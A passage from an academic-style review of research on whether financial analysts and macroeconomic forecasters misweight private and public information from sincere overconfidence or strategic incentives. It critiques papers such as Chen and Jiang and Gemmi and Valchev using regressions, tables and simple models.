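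$$1 - \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.4} = -0.25.$$

A researcher who later measures the analysts' ability will find that the weaker one overweights and the stronger one underweights, even though neither is trying to impress anyone.

An analyst's track record also affects the slope. Suppose two analysts both have an efficient weight of 0.4. One has been lucky and uses 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.2. The other has been unlucky and uses 0.3, which gives a slope of −0.33. So overweighting increases with track record among analysts of equal ability, and decreases with ability among analysts with equal records. Chen and Jiang found both relationships.

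In a footnote, they argue that analysts who don't know their own ability could not produce a relationship between misweighting and ability. They write the analyst's weight as the best guess from the track record plus an error $\delta$, which is positive if the analyst is overconfident, and say that the average misweighting is $\delta$ regardless of ability. This is true of the average across all analysts with the same record, but the regression compares analysts within that group who differ in ability. Those analysts all make the same guess, so the amount by which the guess exceeds $h$ falls one for one as $h$ rises.

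In another footnote, Chen and Jiang infer that analysts take their own ability into account when choosing their weights. If analysts chose the weights without knowing their ability, the abler ones would make forecasts closer to the consensus, because their signals are less noisy. In the data, abler analysts' forecasts are further from the consensus, with a correlation of 0.18 between ability and relative distance.

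But analysts can do that imperfectly by learning from their records. Suppose past results lead the analyst with an efficient weight of 0.3 to use 0.34, and the one with an efficient weight of 0.5 to use 0.46. If the consensus typically misses earnings by 10 cents, the weaker analyst's forecasts will typically be 6.2 cents from the consensus and the stronger analyst's 6.5 cents. The abler analyst is therefore further from the consensus, yet the slopes are still 0.12 for the weaker analyst and −0.09 for the stronger one. The correlation between ability and distance from the consensus rules out analysts knowing nothing about their own ability, but not the partial ignorance of someone with a short and noisy record.

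Chen and Jiang's statistical treatment of the track record doesn't solve the problem either. Because the record and ability are correlated, they use only the part of the record that ability doesn't predict, which attributes everything the two have in common to ability. The coefficient of −1.452 therefore compares abler analysts with weaker ones in general, although the paper describes it as comparing analysts with similar records. Holding the record fixed would make the coefficient more negative. Analysts who learn imperfectly would produce a negative coefficient whether or not the record is held fixed.

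Chen and Jiang also use an outside measure of ability, whether an analyst was chosen for *Institutional Investor* magazine's All-American research team. The better analysts again have lower slopes. But the paper counts analysts as stars throughout the sample if the magazine chose them in any year from 1988 to 2000. An analyst first chosen in 1998 is therefore already a star in 1990, when no one, including the analyst, could have known about the selection. A better test would count only selections announced by the time of each forecast. Stars who learned correctly from their selection would then have the same slope as other analysts, while strategic stars would still exaggerate less.

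### Other sincere explanations for the ability result

Part of the relationship with ability may be luck, because the ability score includes the same forecasts that Chen and Jiang use to estimate the slopes. If an analyst forecasts $1.20 when the consensus is $1.00 and the company happens to earn $1.30, that raises the ability score and lowers the slope. The analysts made an average of about 27 forecasts per company, and forecasts for the same quarter share one outcome, so luck doesn't average out quickly. But limiting the sample to analysts with at least 30 forecasts for a company barely changes the coefficients (−1.531 and −1.074), so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

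Careless forecasting is harder to exclude. Random noise in a forecast raises the slope and sometimes pushes the forecast to the wrong side of the consensus, which lowers the ability score. Careless analysts will therefore look less able and more inclined to overweight. The star ranking doesn't remove this possibility, since *Institutional Investor* presumably doesn't choose many careless analysts.

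A simple kind of overconfidence can also produce a negative relationship with ability. Suppose analysts know how they compare with one another, but all believe their signals are $\lambda$ times as precise as they really are. Their slopes are

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)(1-h),$$

which fall as ability rises. If they all believe their signals are twice as precise as they are, an analyst with an efficient weight of 0.1 has a slope of 0.45, and one with an efficient weight of 0.5 has a slope of 0.25. Strong analysts have less room to exaggerate because they should already rely mostly on their own evidence.

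This kind of overconfidence probably can't explain the estimated drop in slope by itself. Under the formula for the ability score, the efficient weight is 0 at the 25th percentile and about 0.57 at the 75th. Even unlimited overconfidence could therefore lower the slope by only about 0.57 between those percentiles, less than the 0.79 and 0.64 that Chen and Jiang estimate.

One of their less prominent results is more informative about overconfidence. When they leave ability out of the regression, analysts with better track records overweight less. If success simply made analysts overconfident, those with better records should overweight more. If analysts learned correctly from their records, there would be no relationship. Strategic analysts could produce the negative relationship, but so could careless analysts or sincere ones who learn too little from their own results.

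In all these explanations, analysts' weights don't rise in proportion to their ability. The ability test establishes this pattern, and bluffing by weak analysts is only one possible reason for it. Linnainmaa, Torous and Yae (2015) also find a large role for ignorance in another pattern, the tendency for an analyst's errors to repeat. They estimate that about 60% of this tendency comes from analysts' uncertainty about what process generates a company's earnings. In their model, analysts learn some features of the process but not others.

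### Trading commissions and underwriting

Chen and Jiang also test whether analysts misweight information more when doing so would earn them more. Brokerages often tie analysts' pay to trading commissions, so a bold forecast is worth more to an analyst if the share is heavily traded. As expected, analysts overweight good news more for heavily traded shares. They don't do this for bad news, perhaps because anyone can buy on good news, but most people can sell only shares they already own.

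The coefficient of 0.726 is the increase in the slope for an extra $1 billion of trading a day, but the median share in the sample traded only $5.6 million a day. Moving from the 25th percentile ($1.7 million) to the 75th ($19.1 million) raises the slope by only about 0.01. The commission incentive might matter for the few most heavily traded companies, but it can't explain much of the average slope of 0.75.

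Analysts whose employers had underwritten a company's securities in the previous two years weighted evidence much as other analysts did. For analysts whose employers would do so in the next two years, the slope for good news was about 1.65 higher. An analyst who simply liked the company would have no obvious reason to stop liking it after the deal.

But companies may choose banks whose analysts already like them, in which case sincere optimism leads to the deal, rather than the prospect of a deal leading to optimism. Chen and Jiang try to address this by predicting future deals from the bank's size, its past underwriting and similar facts. The estimated effect is 2.45, but it is significant only at the 10% level, and they are reluctant to rely on it. One of their predictors, the share's return over the previous two years, could also make an analyst sincerely optimistic.

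With either estimate, the total slope is above 2, but $1-h/k$ can't exceed 1 if the weight is positive. Taken literally, a slope that high means that the more these analysts' forecasts exceeded the consensus, the further earnings fell below it. Chen and Jiang interpret the coefficient as 165% more weight on good news, but it can't measure weight alone.

Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts gave companies' own earnings guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justified before share offerings and other events that could bring their banks business. This made the analysts' forecasts less accurate, but their banks tended to win the underwriting afterwards. Winning that business makes a strategic motive more believable, although a company might also reward an analyst who sincerely trusted its managers.

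### Misweighting and time to the outcome

Another test uses the timing of forecasts. Chen and Jiang reason that investors are more likely to remember and punish an error made shortly before the earnings release, and that the gain from misleading them then lasts for less time. A strategic analyst should therefore become more careful as the release approaches, while an analyst unaware of their bias should not.

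The forecasts improve as the release approaches. The slope for good news is 0.354 higher for each extra 100 days before the release, which the paper describes as 35.4% more overweighting. The overshoot rate for good news falls from about 0.8 two years before the release to 0.5 one month before it. For bad news it rises from about 0.25 to 0.5 over the same period, so both kinds of forecast look efficient within a month of the release.

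But the overshoot rates don't show that analysts change the *weights* they put on their signals. Two years before the release, about 80% of favourable forecasts were too high, and so were up to 75% of unfavourable ones. If nearly all analysts add a favourable amount to their forecasts and that amount shrinks over time, the same pattern will appear even if everyone weights their signals efficiently.

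The regression can't separate the two possibilities, because it lets the slope vary with time but not the intercept. General optimism that fades will appear as a falling slope for good news and a rising one for bad news, which is what Chen and Jiang found. For favourable forecasts made a year before the release, their estimates imply a slope above 1, which is another sign that it includes more than the weight on a signal. A regression with an intercept that also changed over time would be a better test. (The ability result doesn't have this particular problem. If abler analysts were merely less optimistic, the coefficients for good and bad news would have opposite signs, and they have the same sign.)

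Optimism that fades as the release date approaches still fits the incentive theory, since analysts could be inflating their forecasts less over time. But sincere optimism could fade too. Two years before a release, there is little hard evidence about the quarter, so an analyst who likes the company can imagine new products selling well. As sales figures and results from earlier quarters arrive, they leave less room for hope, and the analyst can become more accurate while remaining just as inclined to optimism.

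The slope can change even if an analyst's overconfidence stays the same. Chen and Jiang argue that greater accuracy near the release can't explain the timing result, because the slope measures the ratio of the two weights and not the precision of the evidence. That is true if the ratio stays the same, but an analyst who always believes their signals are twice as precise as they are has a slope of $0.5(1-h)$. If private evidence improves faster than public evidence as the release approaches, $h$ rises and the slope falls.

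Another way to tell sincere from strategic optimism is to see whether analysts learn from their mistakes. Chen and Jiang found that analysts who had been too optimistic in the past tended to weight later evidence more optimistically. More experienced analysts also underweighted bad news more. Both results are consistent with deliberate optimism, but Chen and Jiang acknowledge that analysts might just fail to learn.

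### The walk-down

Analysts' average forecast for a company tends to start too high and fall as the earnings announcement approaches, a pattern that researchers call the walk-down. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) examines the allegation that companies and analysts do this on purpose, first supporting the share price with optimistic forecasts and then lowering them to a target the company can beat. The paper links the pattern to managers' incentives to sell shares after the announcement, either for the company or for themselves.

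If this is right, accurate forecasts near the release needn't mean that analysts have started to care more about accuracy. They might be moving from deliberate optimism to deliberate pessimism, and a researcher who measures their bias partway through will find none. To check whether bad news explained their results, Chen and Jiang removed analysts who revised more than 75% of their forecasts for a company downwards. The slope was still negative, at −0.087. But this removed only about 15% of the observations and left in analysts who lowered their forecasts less often.

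The average forecast can also fall without any individual analyst changing their mind, if more pessimistic analysts join later. Joshi (2013), in *Analyst Pessimism and Forecast Timing (Digest Summary)*, describes research on forecasts from 1989 to 2010 in which analysts who started covering a year's earnings in its last six months were more pessimistic than those who had started earlier. The effect was stronger for shares that were cheaper and less risky to sell short, which suggests that the pessimists were waiting until their views could generate trades, and this would make their timing strategic even if every forecast was sincere.

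Forecasters without company managers to please also produce a walk-down. Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng (2023), in *On the Origins of Forecast Walk-Downs*, found one in forecasts of US economic growth, both in an anonymous survey of professional economists and in the Federal Reserve staff's projections. They attribute it to recessions, which arrive suddenly and are hard to predict, so forecasters miss the downturn at first and cut their estimates as it becomes visible. Errors in growth forecasts were nearly twice as large in downturns as in upturns, and revisions to those forecasts accounted for nearly half the variation over time in revisions to forecasts of total company earnings. Patatoukas and colleagues don't reject the strategic explanation, but their results show that a walk-down alone doesn't establish it.

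It may not even be the usual pattern for individual analysts. *Understanding Analyst Behavior* (Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn, 2022) compared each analyst's first and last forecasts of a company's annual earnings in 182,712 cases.

| First forecast | Last forecast | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too low | 23.6% |
| Too high | Too high | 24.5% |
| Too low | Too low | 39.6% |
| Too low | Too high | 12.3% |

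Only the first row shows a walk-down from optimism to a target the company can beat. It occurs slightly less often than the 25% that Jensen and colleagues would expect if all four outcomes were equally likely, so they consider it too rare to be a general strategy. But 25% isn't a very good benchmark, because an analyst who starts too high is more likely to end too high. It is better to compare the two kinds of reversal, and analysts went from too high to too low almost twice as often as the reverse.

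Other details in their study fit a deliberate walk-down less well. Most forecasts that started too high were about as likely to end just above the company's earnings as just below them. Walk-downs were also slightly less common in years when managers issued guidance (22.9% of cases) than in years when they didn't (24.1%). The clearest sign of shading is that analysts who were pessimistic from the start were 9% to 38% more likely to finish just below the company's earnings than just above them, depending on how pessimistic they had been. Companies can therefore get a beatable target when an analyst starts with a low forecast and doesn't raise it enough.

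### Good news left out of the forecast

*Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?* (Barth, Landsman and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that analysts do this on purpose. Companies narrowly beat the forecasts much more often than they narrowly miss them. The paper's March 2026 revision attributes about 66% of this asymmetry to the analysts, whereas many researchers have assumed that managers adjust the accounts to beat the forecasts.

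Barth and colleagues found that analysts revise their earnings forecasts by too little while making larger changes to their target price for the share or their recommendation to buy or sell in the same report. This "bundling" predicts the later earnings surprise. Small positive surprises outnumbered small negative ones by 2.43 to 1 in the original forecasts. After Barth and colleagues used estimates from other data to remove the bias that bundling predicted, the ratio fell to 1.49. An even split would be a ratio of 1, so the correction removes about 66% of the excess (0.94 of 1.43).

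This evidence is better than a comparison of forecasts made a year apart, because the analyst has the same information when writing every part of the report. An analyst who raises the target price has evidently noticed the good news. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) compares analysts' recommendations with their forecasts for the same reason. Barth and colleagues also found that companies whose analysts bundled more relied less on accounting adjustments to meet the forecasts, as one would expect if the analysts had already lowered those forecasts to help them.

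Some of this could still be innocent. A large new order might make a company more valuable without adding much to this quarter's earnings, and a careful analyst might raise the target price first and wait for firmer evidence before changing the forecast. Bundling predicts surprises in the earnings being forecast, so analysts must be leaving some relevant news out of their forecasts, but they might do so because they are too cautious.

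Analysts sometimes practically admit that their forecasts are too low. The American Accounting Association's *In revising their forecasts of companies' current earnings, analysts accentuate the negative* (2019) describes a study by Philip Berger, Charles Ham and Zachary Kaplan of 8,860 analysts over 71 quarters. Analysts had about a 13% chance of raising a forecast for the current quarter and a 19.5% chance of lowering it. They raised target prices and forecasts of later earnings more often than they cut them. Some also told clients, without changing their forecast, that a company would beat or miss it, and predictions of a beat outnumbered predictions of a miss by about 30%.

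When analysts write that a company will probably beat their forecast, they don't seem to believe the forecast. Overconfidence and sincere optimism can't easily explain this, because the two inconsistent estimates come from the same person. Berger, Ham and Kaplan think the main reason is that managers want forecasts they can beat, while paying clients want accurate information. Here analysts favour management by forecasting too low, whereas Chen and Jiang found optimism at longer horizons, so the direction of a strategic bias can depend on how far ahead the forecast is made.

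### Both motives at once

An analyst can be both strategic and biased. Bosquet, de Goeij and Smedts (2015), in *Analysts' earnings forecasts*, extend Chen and Jiang's model to allow for both. In their model, the analyst first combines private and public information, and may give the private information too much weight. The analyst then adjusts the result to suit their incentives, by an amount that doesn't depend on whether they have any private information. Bosquet and colleagues found that analysts both overweight their private information and inflate their forecasts.

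They interpret the overweighting as overconfidence and the inflation as strategy. The regression alone doesn't justify those labels, since either pattern could be strategic or sincere. They assign a motive to each part of the error in their model, before analyzing the data.

The timing also supports the labels. An earlier version of the work, *Coexistence and Dynamics of Overconfidence and Strategic Incentives* (2009), follows the two parts through the forecasting period. Analysts overweight private information throughout, but the added amount starts positive and becomes negative in the last revision, which makes it easier for the company to beat the forecast.

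This differs from Chen and Jiang's finding that weighting becomes nearly efficient in the last month. A change over time in how much forecasts are inflated could explain the difference. In Chen and Jiang's regression, early inflation can look like overweighting of good news until the inflation goes away. Once a model treats the inflation separately, some overweighting may remain right up to the release.

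The change of sign is also hard to explain as sincere optimism. Fading optimism should approach zero, but these analysts became too pessimistic just when companies wanted forecasts they could beat. The persistent overweighting is more ambiguous, because it could come from overconfidence, noise or a desire to stand out.

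## Surveys of macroeconomic forecasters

Economists who forecast growth and inflation rarely have inside information of the kind a company analyst might hear from a manager. They rely mostly on public data, and researchers can often find out which data they had. Researchers can therefore study misweighting in another way, by estimating how much of a change in a forecast the public data explain and treating the rest as the forecaster's response to a private signal.

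Three teams of economists have studied the same American survey, and all found that forecasters rely too heavily on something of their own. The teams disagree about whether the forecasters believe the numbers they submit and whether they react too much or too little to one another's forecasts.

### Splitting a revision into public and private parts

Adam and colleagues use the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. About 40 forecasters predict the current quarter and the next four, so researchers can see how each forecaster revises a prediction for a given quarter as it approaches. The data cover 14 variables, including GDP, consumer prices, unemployment and interest rates. The series start between 1968 and 1992 and end in 2016.

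The questionnaire prints the latest official figures next to the answer boxes, so forecasters almost certainly see them. Each forecaster had predicted those figures a quarter earlier, which lets Adam and colleagues calculate how much the figures surprised each person.

Suppose that in February a forecaster expects growth of 2% in the current quarter, and the survey form in May shows that it was 3%. The public news is one percentage point for this forecaster, but only 0.2 points for a colleague who expected 2.8%. If forecasters typically raise their year-end forecasts by 0.3 points for each point of surprise, and the first forecaster raises theirs by 0.5, the typical response to the news leaves 0.2 points of the increase unexplained.

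The full calculation takes two regressions, which Adam and colleagues run for forecasts one, two and three quarters ahead. The first explains each revision:

$$\text{revision} = a_i + \gamma \cdot \text{public news} + \eta \cdot \text{previous forecast} + \text{residual}.$$

Here $a_i$ is a constant for each forecaster, and the public news includes the surprises in all 14 variables at once. The equation includes the previous forecast because new evidence should make people rely less on their old forecast. Adam and colleagues treat the residual as mostly private information.

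The second regression tests whether the public news, the previous forecast and the residual predict the forecaster's eventual error. If the forecaster used all the evidence efficiently, none of them would, as in Chen and Jiang's test. The error here is the outcome minus the forecast, the reverse of Chen and Jiang's definition, so a negative coefficient on a piece of news means that forecasters overreacted to it.

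Adam and colleagues found that forecasters overreacted to the residual for the great majority of variables and horizons. The forecasters stuck too closely to their previous forecasts in every case, and they usually underreacted to public news.

### The case for overconfidence

One mistaken belief could produce all these results. In Adam and colleagues' model, forecasters get a private signal about the economy each quarter and underestimate how noisy it is, so they react too strongly to the latest signal. They also trust their previous forecast too much, because they built it from earlier signals that they overrated. As a result, they give too little weight to the official data.

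The mistake is large. Adam and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match eight features of the one-quarter-ahead forecasts, separately for each variable. For most variables, forecasters behave as if the standard deviation of the noise in their signals were between a half and a fifth of its true value. Because precision is the inverse of variance, they overrate the precision of their signals by a factor of 4 to 25. The analyst in the running example, whose efficient weight is 0.25, would instead use a weight between 0.57 and 0.89.

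The model assumes that forecasters report what they believe, so its good fit can't show that they do. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained why forecasters rely so much on private information, but they list a wish to differ from other forecasters as one possible reason.

### The case for strategic reporting

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, argue for that explanation. They use the same survey but measure public news differently, as last quarter's consensus minus the forecaster's own forecast that quarter. They regress each forecaster's error on this gap and on the forecaster's revision.

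For forecasts three quarters ahead, the coefficient on the revision is negative for 13 of 15 variables, significantly for 12. The coefficient on the consensus gap is positive and significant for all 15, ranging from 0.44 to 0.93. Gemmi and Valchev conclude that forecasters give the consensus too little weight compared with their own information, which people who simply overreact to all news wouldn't do.

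In their model, forecasters hold accurate beliefs but want to stand out, much like the contest entrants in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. Each chooses a forecast $f$ of the true value $z$ to minimise the expected value of

$$(f-z)^2 - \lambda\,(f-\bar f)^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average forecast and $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much they gain from being different. If $p_y$ is the precision of the private signal and $p_c$ that of all the public information, the weight on the private signal in the simplest version of the model comes to

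$$k = \frac{p_y}{p_y + (1-\lambda)p_c}.$$

As with the contest entrant, a sincere forecaster could use the same weight as a strategic one, in this case by believing that the precision of their signal was $p_y/(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, they believe the signal is twice as precise as it is. Both forecasters also divide the remaining weight between different kinds of public information in the same way, so in this version of the model we can't tell them apart by their responses to public data either.

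Gemmi and Valchev say in an earlier version of their work, *Public Information and Survey Expectations* (2021), that overconfidence and strategic reporting each fit all of its findings. They therefore looked for evidence that would favour one explanation.

Their best evidence comes from forecasts the Federal Reserve's staff prepare for its policy meetings. The Fed publishes these only after five years, and its staff don't compete for clients. If forecasters exaggerate for commercial reasons, the staff forecasts shouldn't show the same pattern. The table gives the coefficients for six of the 11 variables in both sets of forecasts.

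| Variable | Revision, survey | Revision, Fed staff | Consensus gap, survey | Consensus gap, Fed staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | −0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Real GDP | −0.34 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| GDP price index | −0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Consumer prices | −0.48 | −0.03 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| State and local government spending | −0.83 | −0.60 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Federal government spending | −0.84 | −0.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

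The Fed's staff overreacted to new information only on government spending. Gemmi and Valchev say that this was also the only variable on which the staff gave the consensus too little weight, but their own estimates show that the staff did so on consumer prices as well, where the coefficient of 1.11 is significant and larger than in the survey. The staff estimates come from a single series of forecasts and are much less precise than the survey estimates. For the GDP price index, the margin of error on the staff's 0.39 includes the survey's 0.81.

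The absence of overreaction is the clearer result, but it needn't come from incentives. Many economists contribute to the Fed's forecast. If each of them is overconfident and their errors differ, combining their judgements will cancel much of the overreaction. Gemmi and Valchev assume instead that the staff share all their evidence and forecast as one person would. The comparison also involves different people, and the Fed may hire more careful forecasters or train them better.

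They also found that forecasters underreact more to the previous consensus than to the latest official figure for the variable they are forecasting. Someone who wants to stand out has a special reason to avoid the consensus, because it indicates what rivals are likely to forecast. But a forecaster who sincerely thinks that rivals are badly informed would also discount their forecasts more than official data. The published version, *Biased surveys* (2026), keeps the strategic explanation and reports further tests that support it.

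### Mixed reactions to public signals

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, draw the opposite conclusion. They studied year-ahead inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020 and also found that forecasters revise too much. They say that strategic reporting and ordinary overconfidence both fit this result, so they looked at how forecasters respond to particular public signals.

They regress forecasters' errors directly on each signal, such as the level of the previous consensus or a change in the exchange rate. The coefficient on the consensus is −0.19, which they interpret as overreaction. Forecasters also overreacted to recent inflation but underreacted to the unemployment rate and exchange rates.

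Broer and Kohlhas argue that neither simple theory can produce this mixture. In the standard strategic models, forecasters put too much weight on their private signals but combine the public ones correctly, so public signals shouldn't predict their errors. The same is true if forecasters are only overconfident about their own evidence. If they overreact to all news, every coefficient should be negative.

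Their proposed explanation is that forecasters overrate their own information and also think it is better than other people's. Many public signals, including the consensus, depend on what other people know, so a forecaster who underrates that knowledge will misread the signals in two ways.

Suppose the consensus moves by 0.8 points when expected inflation moves by one point, but a forecaster thinks the other forecasters are poorly informed and the consensus moves by only 0.4. If the consensus then rises by 0.4 points, the forecaster will infer that expected inflation has risen by a full point, when half a point would be right. This leads to overreaction. But the forecaster will also overestimate the noise in the consensus, which leads to underreaction. The first effect matters more relative to the second when the signal is more precise. Broer and Kohlhas found stronger overreaction to the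 more precise signals, as this account predicts.

The survey also provides evidence about beliefs, because it asks forecasters to give probabilities for different ranges of inflation. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on how one calculates them. A strategic forecaster who moved the whole range away from the consensus, but kept its honest width, would also miss more often, though usually only slightly. If the contest entrant raised the weight on the signal from 0.25 to 0.43, the entrant's range would still contain the outcome about 93% of the time. The survey's lower rates therefore suggest some sincere overconfidence, unless forecasters also narrow their ranges to look well informed.

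The evidence that forecasters rate their rivals' forecasts below their own is more indirect. It comes mainly from company managers in New Zealand, whose answers imply that they think their own inflation forecasts are 45% more accurate than other managers'. In a German survey of financial experts, respondents put about twice as much weight on private information as they thought others did, but the difference was only borderline significant.

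### Where the papers disagree

Adam and colleagues mostly agree with Gemmi and Valchev about how the submitted forecasts behave, but the two groups disagree about whether those forecasts are what the forecasters believe.

Broer and Kohlhas also disagree with Gemmi and Valchev about the facts. For the GDP price index, Broer and Kohlhas estimate a coefficient of −0.19 on the previous consensus, while Gemmi and Valchev estimate 0.81. One paper uses forecasts a year ahead and the other uses forecasts three quarters ahead, but the main difference is that Broer and Kohlhas's regression uses the level of the consensus, while Gemmi and Valchev's uses its distance from the forecaster's own previous forecast.

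Gemmi and Valchev argue that leaving out the previous forecast makes the other regression misleading. Forecasters whose own forecasts were high last quarter tend to have faced a high consensus too. If they stick too closely to their old forecasts, as Adam and colleagues found they do, their new forecasts will be too high when the consensus was high, even if they gave the consensus too little weight. The negative coefficient still shows that forecasters failed to use information they had, but it doesn't measure how much weight they gave the consensus.

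The sign also changes with the horizon. When Broer and Kohlhas look two quarters ahead instead of four, their coefficient on the consensus becomes 0.11, which would mean underreaction. Their theory allows for either sign, which makes it harder to disprove.

Gemmi and Valchev's regression has a different weakness, because random noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose forecasters have no private information and no wish to stand out, and all honestly report the same estimate, apart from independent slips that change from quarter to quarter. A slip this quarter appears on both sides of the regression, as in Chen and Jiang's, and here it makes the coefficient on the revision negative. A slip last quarter affects both the revision and the consensus gap, and its effects cancel only if the gap has a positive coefficient of the same size. In the real survey, the gap's coefficient is somewhat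 larger than that for every variable, so noise alone can't explain it. Gemmi and Valchev still find a positive coefficient after removing outliers more strictly, but that doesn't remove ordinary noise. Broer and Kohlhas's coefficients on public signals don't have this problem, because a forecaster's slips don't affect the consensus much or the exchange rate at all.

### Anonymity

The survey publishes each person's forecasts under an identification number instead of a name. Clients cannot see who made a bold forecast, so forecasters seem to have nothing to gain by exaggerating. If they overreact anyway, this suggests that they believe their forecasts.

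Gemmi and Valchev reply that most respondents also publish forecasts under their own names, often as part of a consulting business. Respondents submit these same forecasts to the anonymous survey because producing a second set would be extra work. Gemmi and Valchev say they have direct evidence of this. If they are right, an anonymous forecast can be strategic even though the forecaster gains nothing from the survey, because it is a copy of one written for clients.

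Researchers could test for strategic exaggeration by comparing people's anonymous forecasts with the ones they publish under their own names for the same variable and date. If the anonymous forecasts were consistently closer to the consensus, that would suggest strategic exaggeration in the published ones. Identical forecasts would be much less informative, because an honest forecaster and one who simply copied an exaggerated published forecast into the anonymous survey would both give the same number twice. Researchers would then need to pay forecasters for the accuracy of a private answer, and pay enough that they reconsidered their forecasts.

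Researchers could also change what forecasters know about their rivals. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects predictions about research results, describes an experiment that does this in a monthly survey by ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim. Randomly chosen experts learn what share of the other forecasters had predicted lower German growth than they did. An honest forecaster who learns that most forecasts were lower should, if anything, lower their own. One who moves further from the crowd probably wants to stand out. If forecasters don't react, it will be hard to say why, because those who want to be different and those who think little of their rivals both have reasons to leave their forecasts unchanged.

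### Variables that fit neither theory

Although forecasters overreact to news about some variables, Adam and colleagues found that they revise their forecasts of unemployment and the three-month Treasury rate too little. Their overconfidence model can't explain this, because they prove that it always implies excessive revisions. Gemmi and Valchev's model also implies excessive revisions whenever forecasters want to stand out. When Gemmi and Valchev estimated the strength of that motive in 2021, they reported results for 13 of their 15 variables, omitting unemployment and the three-month Treasury rate.

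The estimates for the other variables also fit poorly with a theory about publicity. $\lambda$, which measures the wish to stand out, is 0.90 for state and local government spending and 0.87 for federal government spending, but only 0.61 for consumer prices and 0.47 for real GDP. Clients and newspapers presumably care far more about growth and inflation than about state and local government spending. Government spending is also where the Fed's staff, who have no clients to impress, overreacted. Noise is a more natural explanation, if forecasters take less care over figures that few people read.

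The strategic model also underpredicts the coefficient that Gemmi and Valchev emphasise most, the one on the consensus gap. With the estimated parameters, it predicts 0.21 for nominal GDP and 0.13 for real GDP, but the actual coefficients are 0.75 and 0.57. So even if forecasters exaggerate to stand out, most of their apparent neglect of the consensus must have another cause.

### What counts as private information

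Adam and colleagues never observe private information, which is the weakest point in their method. They infer it from whatever remains after accounting for the public information they know about, so they also count any public news they missed as private.

They argue that they can't have missed much, because a handful of common factors drive most of the economy and their 14 variables should capture those factors. They also get similar results when they add changes in the consensus. But the figures on the questionnaire mostly describe the previous quarter, and forecasters reply well into the next one. By then, oil prices may have jumped or the Fed may have made an announcement.

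Adam and colleagues tried to check that the residual is private by splitting it into the average across all forecasters and each person's difference from that average. Errors fall when they replace a person's residual with the average, and rise when they use only the individual difference. They report a coefficient of about −1 on the individual difference, which means that it contains no useful information about the outcome.

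This is what one would expect if forecasters had noisy private signals, but it would happen at any weight. In the simple model from the start, where $f = ky + (1-k)c$, a forecaster's error is

$$z - f = \frac{1-k}{k}\,(\text{average part}) - (\text{individual part}).$$

The coefficient on the individual part is −1 whether $k$ is efficient or far too large, so this check doesn't provide evidence of overconfidence. It also can't establish that the residual is private. If the average part were public news the researchers had missed, and the individual part were careless noise, replacing the residual with the average would still make the forecasts more accurate.

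The residual also includes honest differences in how forecasters interpret public data, because the first regression assumes that everyone responds to a given surprise the same way.

Public news that a study leaves out can make forecasters look either less or more overconfident than they are. If forecasters use that news efficiently, mixing it with their private signals makes their overreaction to those signals look smaller than it is. But Broer and Kohlhas's results suggest that forecasters overreact to some public signals. If a study left out a jump in the oil price, a forecaster who overreacted to it would appear overconfident about private evidence, even though everyone had seen the same news.

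## Insiders' reports compared with their own prices, purchases and internal papers

When researchers have only an insider's forecasts and the outcomes, they usually cannot tell whether the insider's optimism was sincere or strategic. They can learn more if they have other evidence of what the insider believed, such as a price they charged, a purchase they made with their own money or a paper they wrote for colleagues. A bank that tells its regulator a borrower is safe, but charges that borrower a high interest rate, may not believe what it told the regulator.

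### What a second trace can measure

Let $r$ be the insider's report, $b$ the estimate they believe and $z$ the true value. The error in the report is then

$$r - z = (r - b) + (b - z).$$

The error in a report has a strategic part, the gap between report and belief ($r-b$), and a sincere part, the gap between belief and truth ($b-z$). If an analyst forecasts $1.20 but privately expects $1.10, and the company earns $1.00, half of the 20-cent error is strategic. The other half could be bias or bad luck, so researchers need many cases to tell them apart.

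Outsiders can't see $b$, so researchers use the second trace instead. This works only if the trace depends on the belief and is free of the incentive that distorts the report. Managers who expect a court to read their emails may be as reassuring in them as in public, which would make them look sincere. A trace can also be subject to a different incentive that distorts it in the opposite direction, which can make an honest insider look like a liar. Some traces barely depend on belief. If a company puts its employees' pensions into its own shares by default, those holdings are weak evidence of what the employees think of its prospects.

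The trace is rarely in the same units as the report. For example, the trace may be an interest rate and the report a probability of default. Researchers therefore usually can't calculate $r-b$, so they check whether the report and the trace rise and fall together, and whether they diverge where the insider gains most from a favourable report.

### An analyst's recommendations and forecasts

Stock analysts publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a share as well as forecasts of the company's earnings, often on the same day. Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that the two have different audiences. They used trade size to separate small investors from large ones, and found that only large investors discount recommendations from analysts whose banks do business with the company. Small investors also bought after a new earnings forecast whether it had gone up or down, so an analyst gains little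 from them by inflating it. Company managers like favourable recommendations, but shortly before an earnings release they prefer forecasts they can beat.

A strategic analyst should therefore inflate the recommendation more than the forecast. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both.

The data cover American companies from 1994 to 2008. For the main comparison, Malmendier and Shanthikumar kept only companies that had recently issued shares, and analysts who were affiliated with some companies but not others. An analyst is affiliated with a company if the analyst's bank underwrote a recent share issue by that company. The researchers paired each recommendation with a forecast the same analyst made for the same company on the same day.

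In the full data, affiliated analysts gave an average recommendation of 3.86 on a five-point scale, against 3.67 for unaffiliated ones, but their earnings forecasts were no higher. They also left "strong buy" recommendations in place for 40 days longer, although they updated their forecasts at almost the same speed. In the paired data, unaffiliated analysts with more favourable recommendations had slightly but not significantly higher forecasts, while affiliated analysts with more favourable recommendations had lower ones. When an affiliated analyst's recommendation was one standard deviation more optimistic, the forecast was lower, relative to the consensus, by 59% of its average shortfall.

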